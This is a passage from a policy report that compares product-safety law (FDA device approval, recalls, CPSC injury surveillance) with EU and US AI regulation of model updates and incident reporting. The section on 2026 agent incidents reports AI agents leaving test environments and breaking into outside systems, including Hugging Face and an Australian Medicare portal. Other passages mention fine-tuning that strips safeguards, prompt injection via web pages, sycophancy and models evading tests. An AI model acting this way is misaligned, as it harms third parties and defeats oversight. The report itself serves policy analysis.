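It would not solve the problem of many customers depending on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a €100,000 claim in a given year. It expects 100 claims. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is

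√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

so the insurer will almost never face more than 130 claims, or €13 million. Now suppose that all the companies use one model, which fails for all of them at once in one year out of 100. The average is still 100 claims a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes €1 billion.

An insurer could limit this risk by covering companies that use different models, but there are only a few large developers to choose from. That may not be enough for the worst cases. Anthropic warned investors in 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

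CSIS proposes that the US government cover catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb, under a scheme modelled on the one for nuclear accidents. It also wants governments to license independent organisations to verify companies' safeguards. Government cover alone would protect victims but give developers less reason to be careful, so Congress could link the two proposals by offering cover only to developers whose models and safeguards had passed an independent examination.

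## Updates and successor models: when an approval carries over

An insurer that bases a toy maker's premium on tests of a model needs to know whether the toy will still run that model next month. The provider of a hosted model can change it for every user overnight by releasing new weights, rewriting the instructions the model receives before each conversation, replacing a filter or connecting a new tool.

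Product approval usually applies to a fixed design. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes the US system for medical devices as an evaluation at one point in time that assumes the device will stay largely the same. Makers of medical AI mostly comply by freezing their software. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on adaptive medical AI, says that devices on the market could in principle keep learning but are generally locked after authorisation.

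Developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to accept freezing a model, which would also delay safety fixes. Product law offers some alternatives: requiring a new assessment only after a large change, approving planned changes in advance, or clearing a new product because it resembles an old one.

### When a change needs a new assessment

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

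Correcting a spelling mistake on a symptom checker's screen clearly isn't a substantial modification. Unless the maker planned for it, replacing the language model behind the checker probably is one, because the evidence of accuracy came from the old model. Offering the checker for children when the maker had it assessed for adults changes its purpose, even if the code stays the same.

A provider that assessed its own system also decides whether a change is substantial. If a notified body issued a certificate, the provider must tell that body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

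Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that keeps learning after release if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be. A provider could write "periodic retraining to improve accuracy", which would cover almost any change. The paper adds that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the Medical Device Regulation, so the maker of a symptom checker may have to judge each update by two tests.

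A general chatbot with no high-risk purpose never had a conformity assessment, so Article 43(4) doesn't apply to it.

### Approving changes in advance

American law has more detailed rules for planned changes. Since 2022 the FDA has had express power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current edition August 2025) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain.

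The plan begins by describing the changes. The FDA recommends a small number, each specific enough to test. It also asks how often the maker will update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every copy will change in the same way.

The next part is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and delivering the update. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The maker must not release a version that fails unless it can resolve the failure. The last part is an impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

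The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices. The maker of an intensive care monitor has a plan that lets it retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still detects unstable patients about as reliably as before. If the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it starts, the maker needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, software that helps doctors examine skin lesions can add new smartphones if their cameras meet a set specification, but a version for patients to use needs a new application.

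A real example is Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the authorised version on the same 300 patients. The protocol required the study to rule out a drop of more than ten percentage points in either sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies) or specificity (the share without it whom the software clears).

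Of the 83 patients with the disease, the new version identified 37 and the old one 34. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from 1.2 percentage points worse to 9.1 percentage points better. The update therefore passed, but the study doesn't establish that the new version is better. The study's authors include members of the maker's staff.

Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices. The studies evidently counted devices differently, but both found that most had no plan. It is unclear why so few makers use them.

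A plan must also keep the device within its intended use. That is a useful boundary for Fibresolve, which addresses one question about one disease. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, so its plan would have to limit what the model can do and how it behaves.

### Clearance by resemblance

Most medical devices that need FDA review before sale go through a route called 510(k), named after a section of American device law. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker usually doesn't need to run a clinical trial.

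The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Some of these chains go back to products that were already on sale when Congress introduced the system in 1976 and that the FDA had never reviewed.

One chain led to the ASR XL, a DePuy hip implant with a metal ball that moved in a metal cup. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. Those devices included old metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely stopped using. DePuy didn't have to run a clinical trial of the ASR XL before selling it in the United States.

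Metal particles from the implants damaged the surrounding tissue. By the time DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. British data suggested that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. Each comparison in the chain may have looked reasonable, but together they allowed a design that nobody had shown to be safe. In 2016 the FDA began to require full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

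A device can also serve as a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices based on recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

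The study doesn't prove that the same flaws passed from one device to the next, because some kinds of device are riskier than others and matching may not remove all of that difference. But an increase this large is a good reason to check why a predicate failed before relying on it.

When a predicate has a change plan, the FDA must compare a new device with the version of the predicate it reviewed, before any changes under the plan. A changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

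### Lighter rules for "similarly safe" models

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has its own version of equivalence. A provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause a systemic risk and knows of no difference that would increase the risk. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences. The provider must justify this in its Model Report.

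In return, the provider doesn't need independent outside evaluators and can skip the Model Report updates the Code otherwise requires every six months for the provider's most capable models. It also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and Model Report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These exemptions make sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model the provider has already examined thoroughly. They should rarely help with a new flagship model, which will normally be more capable than its predecessor.

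The Code's general rule on changes is stricter than the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems in that it has no exemption for planned changes. A provider must update the Model Report whenever it has reason to think a change has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further training, additional tools and more computing power for each answer. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing it, although it can reuse earlier work that is still valid. The provider itself decides whether a change is material.

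### When a modifier becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count everything a provider does to a model after its large initial training run as development of the same model. A provider could spend a year on further training and give the result a new name, and it would still legally be the same model. The provider would still have a duty to assess systemic risks throughout.

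A company that modifies another company's model can become its provider. The Commission assumes that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that can't find out or estimate the original's training computation should instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and it appears not to have changed the one-third figure since publishing them.

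The rule is simple and spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for their own use. But it is a poor guide to safety. For the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 1.02 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 3.4 × 10^24. Training that model further on ten million tokens takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18

operations, about two millionths of the threshold. That can be plenty to remove a model's safeguards. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, largely removed those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. A company that did this to a model and sold the result wouldn't come near the threshold. Repeating the original provider's safeguard tests on the modified model would detect the problem much better than counting operations.

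### Whether AI models could drift in the same way

The Code's equivalence rule has some of the weaknesses of 510(k). A model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's risk assessment, much like a device from before 1976. A model that benefited from the lighter rules can apparently become a reference too, which would allow chains of models that each rely on the one before.

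Small differences can add up along such a chain. Suppose a rule allowed each release to give harmful answers up to half a percentage point more often than the one before. After ten releases, the rate could have risen from 2% to 7%. If testers used 1,000 prompts for each model, the standard error of the difference between the first two would be

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000 + 0.025 × 0.975 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0066

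or 0.66 percentage points. They could easily miss an increase of half a point. The five-point difference between the first and last models would be more than five standard errors, so a direct comparison would almost certainly reveal it. This is a strong reason to copy the FDA's advice to compare each version with the original as well as with the latest one.

Testers can also miss drift when a benchmark is too easy, as AISI's shorter cyber tasks are for the best models. Two models with nearly the same score may differ greatly on harder tasks, so testers would need to add such tasks and run both models on them.

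The Code has a safeguard that 510(k) lacks. If a reference model loses that status, for instance because new evidence suggests its risks are unacceptable, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. An old model is also much easier to retest than an old hip implant, as long as the developer has kept the weights. The AI Office could reduce the remaining risk by requiring every reference model to have had a full assessment of its own, so that no model could rely on a reference that had itself relied on another.

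### Four changes to one chatbot

Suppose an examiner has approved a general chatbot along with a change plan, which no current law requires. The provider then wants to make four changes.

| Change | Could the plan cover it? | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|
| New safety filter | Yes | Run both filters on the same harmful and harmless replies |
| New system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) | Yes for tone and format, no for a new role or audience | Repeat all the safety conversations with the new text |
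| Web browsing and payments | No, though it could cover similar tools later | A new assessment, including web pages that try to trigger payments |
| Further reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers) | Only within narrow limits | Repeat the capability and safeguard tests, with limits set in advance |

The provider should check which harmful replies the new filter misses, as well as how many. If the old filter blocks 980 of 1,000 harmful replies and the new one blocks 985, the new one might still miss ten that the old one caught. If those ten describe suicide methods, the provider should correct the new filter or keep both. The plan should also limit how many harmless replies the new filter blocks, since someone who asks about the signs of an overdose may need the answer urgently.

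A few lines of instructions can change a model's behaviour considerably. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X after an update that was live for 16 hours. xAI blamed outdated code and instructions, and said the underlying model was not the cause. An examiner therefore shouldn't assume a change is minor just because the weights are the same. New instructions are at least easy to test, because software can repeat thousands of conversations before the provider releases them.

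The tools create hazards that the first assessment did not need to cover. A chatbot that could previously harm users only through bad advice can now spend their money, and a web page can contain hidden instructions for it. A spending limit like the shopping assistant's €50 cap would address some of these hazards. Once an examiner has approved the payment tool, the plan could let the provider add more shops under the same limit.

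Reinforcement learning is the hardest of the four to plan for, because training that improves one kind of answer can affect many others. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o using, in part, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became excessively flattering. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days.

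A plan could allow further training with the same methods and similar data, up to a fixed amount of computation. If the new version exceeded a limit on dangerous capabilities or harmful answers, the provider would need a new assessment. The plan should also let human testers stop a release when they notice something that the standard tests don't measure. Even then, a model that behaves differently when it detects a test could pass and still cause harm.

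The provider would also have to test the changes together. With each of the four either on or off, the chatbot has 16 configurations, and a filter that works well on ordinary conversation may not recognise a harmful payment request. The simplest solution is to test the exact combination that users will get and release nothing else. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest, in addition to reviews after major releases. An examiner could use such monitoring to check that the deployed chatbot still has the approved weights, instructions, filters and tools.

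## Incident reporting after release

OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, but users noticed it within days. Physical products also have faults that appear only once many people use them, so product law requires companies to tell the authorities about certain dangers and accidents. Because companies often report late or not at all, American officials also count product injuries treated in hospitals. The EU has copied the reporting duties for AI but has no similar count of injuries involving AI.

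### What product makers must report

In the United States, a company must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product either has a defect that could create a substantial hazard or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. It must report even if nobody has been hurt. If it isn't sure whether it has to report, it can investigate first, normally for up to ten working days. The CPSC treats a company as knowing what it would have learned by looking into complaints with reasonable care, so ignoring them doesn't extend the deadline.

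Some companies still delay reporting hazards. In December 2018 Peloton began receiving reports that its Tread+ treadmill could pull people, pets and objects underneath it. It did not tell the CPSC until March 2021, after more than 150 such reports, including one of a child's death. Peloton later agreed to pay a $19 million penalty, partly for distributing treadmills after the recall.

EU law requires a manufacturer to report a dangerous consumer product immediately, and to report an accident that kills or seriously harms someone without undue delay. An authority that acts against a product posing a serious risk sends an alert through Safety Gate that identifies the product, the hazard and the measures taken. Authorities in other countries then look for the same product and report what they find. Safety Gate spreads warnings quickly, but only after an authority has discovered the danger.

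Medical device makers have more detailed deadlines, which run from when the maker becomes aware of the event.

| Event | EU, to the national authority | US, to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 15 days | 30 days |
| Death or unexpected serious deterioration in health | 10 days | 30 days |
| Serious threat to public health (EU), or a danger that needs urgent action (US) | 2 days | 5 working days |

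American hospitals must also report deaths linked to devices, within ten working days.

### Gaps in the device reports

In 1986 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990, but nobody knows how many problems still go unreported.

The reports that do arrive are often late or incomplete. Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million manufacturers' reports to the FDA from September 2019 to December 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days and 9% took more than six months. Another 15% had missing or invalid dates, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they were on time. In an earlier study, Christina Lalani and colleagues estimated that the FDA's database listed 23% of reports describing a patient's death under another category, such as injury or malfunction,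 so a search for deaths alone would have missed them.

Even a complete set of reports wouldn't provide an injury rate, because the database doesn't record how many people use each device. The FDA does publish most of the reports, and outside researchers could not have measured these problems otherwise.

### Counting injuries in hospitals

The CPSC's National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects injury data from hospitals, so it doesn't depend on manufacturers. It uses a random sample of about 100 of the roughly 5,000 American hospitals with emergency departments, designed to include large, small and children's hospitals. Trained coders read the emergency records, note the type of product, the injury and the patient's age, and briefly describe what happened.

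Each hospital has a weight, which is roughly the number of hospitals it represents. If a hospital has a weight of 60 and treats three people for kettle burns, it adds 180 to the national estimate. The CPSC treats an estimate as unreliable if it is below 1,200 injuries, is based on fewer than 20 cases, or has a standard error of more than a third of its value.

Emergency department records can reveal a problem that is spread over many companies and that no single company's reports could show. The CPSC used them to estimate that injuries from e-scooters, e-bikes and hoverboards more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, to 77,200 a year. But the records often leave out the brand, and they show that a product was involved in an injury, not whether it was defective. They also miss people who never go to an emergency department.

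### The reporting rules for AI

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU has different rules for AI systems than for AI models.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 72: monitoring of high-risk systems | The system is on the market | Continuous, with no date for reporting | None by default; the monitoring plan goes in the technical file |
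| Article 73: incidents with high-risk systems | A serious incident that the system caused, or probably caused | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
| Article 75(1a): high-risk systems under the AI Office | Same as Article 73 | Same as Article 73 | AI Office, which informs the authority in the provider's home country |
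| Article 55(1)(c): models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Code of Practice, for signatories to its safety chapter | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Same as Article 55 |

The reporting deadlines in Article 73 of the AI Act closely follow those for medical devices. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that a provider can send an incomplete first report and finish it later. The maker of a symptom checker will report injuries under medical device law and only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act.

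The duties for high-risk systems will have little practical effect before December 2027. In 2026 the European Union replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance, which the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027. Usually only the rules for models will apply to a plain chatbot. The maker of a talking toy with a small model may have no duty to report under the AI Act, but would still have to report serious accidents under general product law.

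The Commission has published a form for incidents involving models with systemic risk. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. American product law has the same rule. Both rules exist because companies would otherwise hesitate to report doubtful cases.

### What counts as serious

According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act's definition covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

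The word "indirectly" suggests that a provider may have to report harm even when it followed from a user's own decision, such as stopping a medicine because a chatbot advised it. Under medical device law, a user's error similarly counts as an incident if the device's design made the error likely, so a manufacturer can't exclude every case in which a nurse pressed the wrong button.

The provider also has to find out that the harm happened. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that each week about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company can read such a conversation, subject to privacy rules, but it seldom learns what the person did afterwards. A family or hospital is more likely to know about a death, but may not know that a chatbot was involved.

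Slow harm is harder still. Suppose a companion app leaves some users lonelier after six months. No single day contains an incident, and nobody can show for any one user that the app was the cause. Device law has a partial solution called trend reporting, which requires a maker to report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents even if none of them is serious. If an app normally gets 400 complaints a month about dependence, and the complaints are independent, the standard deviation is

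√400 = 20

A month with 500 complaints would be five standard deviations above normal. If providers had to report such rises, they would have to do so even without proof of what had happened to any individual. The AI Act has no such rule. One would be worth adding, although a provider could keep its numbers low by making it hard to complain.

Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act doesn't mention near misses, but the Code of Practice requires providers to consider them when they reassess risks. Providers don't have to report each one.

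### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computers without permission, mostly during testing or internal use.

| Incident | When | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents used the software registry RubyGems in ways the company hadn't intended | May | Independent researchers published their findings in September |
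| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | OpenAI emailed the agency in September |
| OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | July | OpenAI disclosed it publicly and reported it to the AI Office |
| An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations | Summer | Anthropic published a report |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test | 2026 | Google confirmed it nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked |

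The Medicare case has the best public record because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates. The agent was researching medical spending when it entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address the agency uses for tips from the public. Agency staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

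The Australian government learned of the breach 83 days after it happened and 29 days after OpenAI recorded it. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the delay and the form of the notice unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Officials weren't confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them in late September. An inquiry is examining why Australia's security agencies missed the breach.

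If the portal had been in the EU and the breach had counted as serious, the Code's five-day limit would have required a report by about 17 August, more than three weeks sooner. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, because it starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A company that searches its logs carefully therefore takes on more reporting duties than one that doesn't search them.

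The CPSC's reasonable-care rule would reduce this problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June, and that staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. Under a rule like the CPSC's, regulators could ask whether a careful company would have investigated the alert further, and start the reporting deadline from the date that investigation would have found the problem.

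Even the Hugging Face break-in may not meet the definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, doubt that OpenAI had to report it, because it caused no death, injury, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

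OpenAI seems to have decided that the Hugging Face incident was serious enough to report but that slightly lesser ones were not. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that the company had sent no formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm claims of attempted hacking. Euractiv adds that OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board, writing about 18,000 posts. Hennis, who may have confused the wiki with Hugging Face, writes that OpenAI did report the wiki case. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that the case fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. OpenAI has since introduced its own framework for disclosing such behaviour.

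American state laws leave much the same gap. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. Fischer and Presta find that all three states use essentially the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and that none of the known break-ins clearly meets it.

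A better trigger would be unauthorised access to someone else's computer, whatever the damage. Investigators can usually establish within days whether an agent got in, while the harm may stay unclear for months. This trigger would produce some trivial reports, so the law could allow a short form for minor cases.

### The AI Office's questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests went to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models have systemic risk. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Under the 2026 rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a false or misleading reply. The Office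 also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models.

OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

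In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission still had to ask for the number of incidents, which suggests it had learned little through the reporting duty by then.

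The Office has few people to check the answers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team. The Commission wants another 38 staff if the 2027 budget allows.

### Models that never left the company

Lawyers quoted in the Euronews report argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and several of the agents were running in tests or on internal tasks. The exclusion doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an agent's escape hardly fits that definition.

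Once a model is on sale, the Commission can reasonably argue that the provider's duties under Article 55 also cover internal versions that customers never see. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the Commission counts everything built on the same initial training run as one model.

The argument is much weaker for an entirely new model. Its developer hasn't placed it on the market, so the exclusion probably applies until release, even though the most capable models are inside the company during that time. California goes further by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU could close the gap by requiring a report whenever a model affects people outside the company, whether or not it is on the market.

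### An injury survey for AI

A hospital survey could find some of the harm that companies don't see or don't report. Staff at a random sample of hospitals would ask patients treated for self-harm, poisoning or an illness whose treatment was dangerously delayed whether they had consulted a chatbot about it in the past month and, if so, which one. Coders would record the answer next to the diagnosis, as they do for products in NEISS.

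A raw count of young self-harm patients who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice would be hard to interpret. Nearly a fifth of young Americans ask chatbots for such advice, so a similar share among these patients would be little evidence that chatbots contributed to the harm. A much higher share would deserve investigation, but it could also arise because distressed people are more likely to seek advice.

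Comparing the same chatbot before and after an update would be more informative. Suppose 50 patients in the sample mention it in the month before and 90 in the month after, while the numbers for other chatbots stay flat. The standard deviation of the difference is about

√(50 + 90) ≈ 12

so an increase of 40 is unlikely to be chance. The AI Office could then ask the provider what it had changed. A company's own reports might never reveal such a pattern, since each case looks like an individual tragedy and the provider knows about few of them. The survey could also cover small developers that have no reporting duty.

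A public health institute would be the best organization to hold the data. Patients may be less open if they think their answers will go to a technology company or a regulator, and health institutes already handle confidential records. The institute could publish anonymous figures, as the CPSC does, and ask some patients for permission to obtain the conversation from the provider. Some patients will forget, feel ashamed or be too ill to answer, so the totals would probably be too low. Changes over time could still be meaningful if those problems stayed roughly constant.

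The survey would miss rare events. With one in 50 hospitals sampled, an event that happens 100 times a year nationwide would appear about twice, far below the CPSC's minimum of 20 cases. The survey would also miss harms that don't send people to hospital, such as rejected job applications and hacked computers.

For break-ins, the closest equivalent would be collecting reports from victims. EU cybersecurity law already requires many important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, and the form could include a question about whether an AI agent seemed to be involved. But the Medicare portal's operators noticed nothing, so authorities would also need decoy servers that record anyone who enters. Security researchers already use these to study human hackers. Decoys placed at random across the internet could give a rough estimate of how often AI agents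 break in, including agents whose developers aren't looking for break-ins.

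## Recall, withdrawal and restriction

Once a company or an authority learns that a product is dangerous, it has to deal with the units people already have. American recalls get only a small share of these returned or repaired. A hosted AI model is much easier to recall than a kettle, and published weights are much harder. But withdrawing a model can suddenly stop other companies' products from working.

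### From a broken handle to a refund

Suppose the handles of a kettle start to break. The maker or an authority first estimates the risk. EU guidelines recommend describing how an injury could happen, step by step, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the handle breaks on one kettle in 100 during its lifetime, half of the breaks happen while the kettle is full of boiling water, and one of those spills in ten burns someone badly, the probability for each kettle is

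1/100 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/2,000

Under the guidelines, this is a serious risk if the burns could be fatal, and a high risk, one level lower, if they would cause lasting harm but not death.

A maker that knows its kettle is dangerous must act without waiting to be ordered to. Stopping sales protects future customers, but if kettles already sold put people at risk, the maker usually has to recall those too.

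Since December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation has governed recall notices to consumers in the EU, including those for products with their own safety laws, such as kettles and toys. The maker must contact every affected customer it can identify. If it can't reach them all, it must also publish the notice where the others are likely to see it. The notice needs the heading "Product safety recall", a picture of the product, a description of the danger and an instruction to stop using the product immediately. It must not play down the risk with words like "voluntary" or "precautionary", or by mentioning that nobody has reported an accident.

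The maker must normally let customers choose between at least two of three free remedies: repair, replacement, or a refund of at least the price they paid. It can offer just one if the others would be impossible or disproportionately expensive. Customers who wait too long for a repair can ask for their money back.

### Negotiated recalls in the United States

Most American recalls result from negotiation. According to GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), CPSC staff open a case, judge whether a defect creates a substantial hazard, negotiate a corrective action plan with the company, monitor the plan and close the case. In fiscal year 2019, the agency coordinated 259 voluntary recalls covering about 20 million items. Monitoring was weak, with only 61% of companies filing more than three-quarters of their required monthly progress reports.

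The CPSC can order a recall only after offering the company a formal hearing, and the company can then challenge the order in court. In July 2021 the CPSC began such a case against Amazon over more than 400,000 items, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors. It issued its final order in January 2025, and Amazon sued two months later. A consumer advocate quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Arizona consumer watchdogs warn of increasing product recalls* simplified the procedure by saying that the CPSC has to go to court to force a recall, but was right that it can take years.

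A public warning is faster. When Peloton resisted recalling its treadmill in April 2021, the CPSC told families with small children or pets to stop using it, and Peloton agreed to a recall less than three weeks later. Some companies refuse a recall even after a warning. The product safety consultant Don Mays counts 422 recalls in 2025 and estimates that there would have been 541 if every company named in the CPSC's warnings had cooperated. By his estimate, more than a fifth of the recalls the agency wanted didn't happen.

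### How many recalled products come back

The CPSC's results for 865 closed cases, given in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018), show that companies and consumers had returned, repaired or otherwise corrected 65% of the recalled items. But this includes stock in warehouses and shops. Kids In Danger's *Two days at CPSC talking about recall effectiveness and agency priorities* (2017) reports that the rate for products already with consumers was below 10%. Commentators usually put it at 6% and still rely on these data because newer comparable figures are hard to find.

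Both rates can be true at once. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 kettles, of which 620 are unsold and 380 are in people's kitchens, where they could burn someone. If it retrieves all the unsold kettles and 30 of the others, it corrects 65% of the total but only 8% of those in kitchens.

The real rate for consumers may have been even lower, because the data covered only closed cases and the CPSC tends to keep cases with poor results open longer. But GAO points out that people may throw away a cheap product instead of asking for a refund. They are then safe, but the recall counts as a failure in the statistics.

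Williams found that direct contact with customers works best. This is encouraging for AI because the provider of a hosted model can contact its account holders directly, and can correct the product without most of them having to do anything.

### The CPSC after the removals of 2025

In May 2025 President Trump removed the CPSC's three Democratic commissioners without giving a reason. A federal judge reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court let the president remove them again in July while the case continued. Mondaq's *CPSC notification requirements, recalls and recent enforcement actions* explains that the two remaining commissioners voted to transfer nearly all of the commission's authority to its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, before the other one resigned in August. Feldman was then the only commissioner for about a year.

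The commission regained a quorum on 8 September 2026, when the second of two new members took office, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). An appeals court upheld the removals that month. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026) reports that the judge closed the case on 30 November.

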